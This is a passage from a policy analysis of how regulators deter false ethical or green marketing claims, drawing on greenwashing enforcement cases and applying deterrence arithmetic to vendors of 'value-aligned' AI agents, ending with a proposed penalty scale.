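Shares in the German asset manager DWS barely moved in August 2021 when its former head of sustainability accused it of exaggerating its record. Later that month, news of American and German investigations wiped 17%, or about $1.37 billion, off its market value. That loss was over 70 times the $19 million DWS eventually paid the SEC, so investors were probably worried that it would lose clients as well as be fined.

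The comparison suggests that the authorities' involvement mattered more than the accusation, but authorities acted after an allegation in only five cases in the data. Finanzwende, which published the study, also campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

A larger study, *What drives stock market reactions to greenwashing?* (Dorfleitner, Eckberg and colleagues, 2025), found that 296 allegations against large European companies had no average effect on share prices. Returns over 11 trading days were about 4 percentage points lower after allegations involving compliance than after allegations about a company's operations, but only about 22 allegations involved compliance. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) cites earlier research by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, who found that companies lose market value after environmental violations almost entirely because of legal penalties, not damage to their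 reputations. If the same is true of agent vendors, authorities can't leave punishment to the market, and many of these vendors have no listed shares anyway.

There is less evidence about conduct itself. After the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) published five rulings against airlines in 2023, it used AI to monitor about 140,000 airline ads. The ASA's *Clearing the air* reports that only five of the ads, all from one advertiser, broke the rules set out in those rulings. This is encouraging, especially since the ASA can't fine anyone. But the report gives no comparable count from before the rulings, and airlines may have changed their wording for other reasons, such as press coverage or lawsuits.

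A later sweep of travel agents' advertisements had a much worse result. ASA's *Environmental claims by travel agents* reports that 213 of 329 advertisements with green claims (65%) probably broke the rules. Osborne Clarke reports 213 of 319 (67%). Airlines may have learned what to avoid from the rulings against them, while the companies that sell their tickets did not. However, this sweep looked for a wider range of claims, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

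Some companies quickly reoffended. The ASA ruled against Etihad in April 2023 (Palamountain, 2023, *Etihad adverts removed after greenwashing ruling*). By December, it had banned another Etihad advertisement and a second one from Lufthansa (Hogg, 2023, *Air France and Germain airline Lufthansa tried to sneak false environmental claims*). The two airlines account for four of that year's rulings.

The bamboo letters didn't stop every company either. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Textile Fiber Products* lists ten penalty cases between 2013 and 2022. No company appears on the list twice, which might mean that penalties deter better than letters, or that the FTC didn't check again.

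The evidence that enforcement changes advertising is suggestive, and the evidence that it changes the underlying product is weaker. The ASA's monitoring would also help less with agents, because software can find the words "follows your values" in thousands of advertisements, but someone still has to test whether the agent does so.

### Discounts for self-reporting

Vanguard's 25% discount was for cooperation in general, including self-reporting. A vendor interested only in money would report a false claim for such a discount only if the detection probability were above 75%, because it would pay 0.75 × *F* for certain if it reported and expect to pay *p* × *F* if it didn't. At 20%, a vendor facing a $72 million penalty would pay $54 million if it reported itself, but would expect to pay only $14.4 million if it kept quiet.

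Companies have other reasons to report. Australian law requires licensed financial firms to report significant breaches. A vendor might also expect an employee or supplier to report the problem first, or its executives might fear personal liability. A mistake becomes deliberate deception if the company knows about it and hides it. And some managers think they ought to report mistakes.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that an authority can charge offenders who report themselves about what they would otherwise expect to pay without weakening deterrence. Here that is $14.4 million, an 80% discount, which equals a refund of the whole premium. The discount should apply only if the vendor reports before an authority, journalist or customer raises the problem. Otherwise, vendors could keep making false claims until someone became suspicious, then report themselves to get the discount.

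### Remedies other than fines

A refund is the most direct way to compensate customers. Each subscriber in the example would get back $72, the premium for two years. But if the vendor has only a 20% chance of having to pay the refunds, its expected cost is $2.9 million, so it would still profit from lying.

American courts can set even a repeat offender's payment equal to its gain from the violations. Mondaq describes an appeals court decision that upheld a $7.3 million sanction, equal to the defendants' net revenue from violating a 2002 settlement with the FTC. The FTC had to return whatever was left after compensating consumers. Such a sanction removes only the gain from violations the FTC catches, so offenders still profit from any it misses.

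Corrective notices address customers' loss of choice, which fines do not. Vanguard had to display a "Notification of Misconduct" on four web pages for 12 months, and Mercer a similar notice for six months. An agent's vendor could do better by sending Ruth a list of the orders that broke her exclusion, so that she could avoid those products in future. This would cost little if the vendor had kept proper logs.

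Many orders also ban claims that the company can't support. texfash's *Kohl's, Walmart caught greenwashing* reports that the two retailers may not call a textile bamboo, or say that bamboo makes it better for the environment, unless they can substantiate it. Such a ban mostly repeats existing law, but it makes a second offence much more expensive. Outside monitoring, such as that by Inspire's compliance consultant, makes detection more likely, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter. If a monitor raised the detection probability to 80%, a penalty of $18 million would deter as well as $72 million did before.

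Governments can also refuse to buy from companies that have deceived customers. American agencies can exclude a dishonest contractor from federal contracts, usually for up to three years. This could strongly deter a company that sells "value-aligned" AI to parliaments and ministries, but it would hardly affect a vendor that sells only to households. Exclusion can also harm the government if few other suppliers are available, which makes authorities reluctant to use it.

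Competitors are well placed to sue because they know how to test an agent and they lose customers when a rival makes false claims. They could also use lawsuits to harass a smaller rival. Each customer loses too little to justify suing alone, so customers would need a class action, which many terms of service try to prevent. Investors may be a more immediate threat to listed companies. Fleischaker reports that shareholders have filed several AI-washing class actions in 2026.

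### Excessive penalties and changes of government

Penalties can also deter honest vendors from making truthful claims. Suppose a small vendor with 5,000 subscribers earns $360,000 over two years from a truthful value claim, but there is a 1% chance that an authority wrongly finds the claim false. A fixed penalty of $72 million would give the claim an expected cost of $720,000, twice what it earns, so the vendor would drop it. A penalty of five times the gain, or $1.8 million, would reduce the expected cost to $18,000. Penalties should therefore depend on the gain, even if smaller penalties attract less publicity.

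The UK travel sweep may show some of this fear, which contributes to greenhushing. More than 99% of the 362,000 advertisements made no green claim, and the ASA called this a "potential missed opportunity". It suggested that travel agents might be unsure how to follow the rules. But they may have had nothing green to advertise, since flying produces high emissions and most customers want a cheap holiday.

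Enforcement can also change with the government. The SEC set up a task force on climate and ethical investing claims in 2021 and disbanded it in 2024. Enforcement against AI washing has been more stable so far. The FTC announced a group of AI cases in September 2024, and its new leadership brought more than a dozen more in 2025. Fleischaker notes that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, presents these cases as a way to protect innovation from dishonest competitors. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service. It now considered the order an undue burden on innovation.

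Political changes weaken deterrence because a vendor can make a false claim while enforcement is lax and drop it before enforcement resumes. A long limitation period would help, since a later authority could still bring the case. Having several enforcers, such as states, competitors and customers, would also help because they are unlikely to all lose interest at the same time.

Investors may not respond much to new rules. A study in the programme of GRASFI, a research network on sustainable finance, found no significant average share-price reaction to the Green Claims Directive among 1,524 EU companies. Companies with the weakest environmental legitimacy did relatively well, which suggests that investors expected the rules to restore trust in these companies more than to punish them.

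### A proposed scale of penalties

The scale below is a proposal, not existing law. It separates vendors that made an honest mistake from those that never had adequate evidence and those that knew the claim was false. The sums apply to the vendor with a $14.4 million gain and include refunds.

| Conduct | How to recognise it | Total payment | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Adequate tests before the advertisement ran, and a correction within 14 days of discovering the problem | Refund for the period affected, with no fine | Notice to affected customers |
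| Claim without evidence | No adequate tests when the advertisement ran | $18 million | The vendor must stop making the claim until tests support it |
| Known falsehood | Tests, logs or messages show that responsible staff knew of the problem or ignored clear warnings | $72 million | Two years of outside monitoring, possible exclusion from public contracts, and penalties for the people responsible |

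The scale can set a lower penalty for untested claims without encouraging vendors to avoid finding out the truth, because missing evidence is much easier to detect than a hidden lie. An authority can ask every vendor that advertises a value claim for its test report. If this gives an 80% chance of catching a vendor without one, a payment of $14.4 million / 0.8 = $18 million removes the expected gain. A known falsehood may come with a convincing but false report, so the authority might catch only 20% of those, which raises the payment to $14.4 million / 0.2 = $72 million. At these amounts vendors only break even, so an authority should set both payments slightly higher.

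If an untested claim turns out to be true, customers received what they paid for and the vendor only saved the cost of testing. A fine of several times that cost would be enough to deter vendors from skipping tests, without refunds.

It is hard to prove what a company knew, but courts can draw inferences from evidence it doesn't produce. Vanguard called no witness who had worked on creating or promoting the fund, and the judge inferred that such evidence would not have helped its case. An authority could similarly infer that a vendor that deleted its logs after a complaint knew what they contained. It shouldn't draw that inference about a vendor that deletes customers' details on a fixed schedule to protect their privacy.

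Large penalties also fail to deter a vendor that can't pay them. A start-up with $5 million in assets has no more to lose from a $72 million penalty than from a $5 million one, and its owners may already have taken the profits out. Personal penalties help, and so would requiring vendors to carry insurance before they advertise a value claim. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for the test results.

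The penalty scale depends on the probability of detection, which nobody knows. An authority could estimate it by testing a random sample of agents that make value claims. If 20 claims proved false and other investigations had already led to penalties for four of them, the detection probability would be about 20%. With so few cases, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 8% to 42%, and the corresponding penalty would range from $180 million down to $34 million. Until authorities have better data, they can probably deter more false claims by testing more agents than by arguing over the size of the fine.
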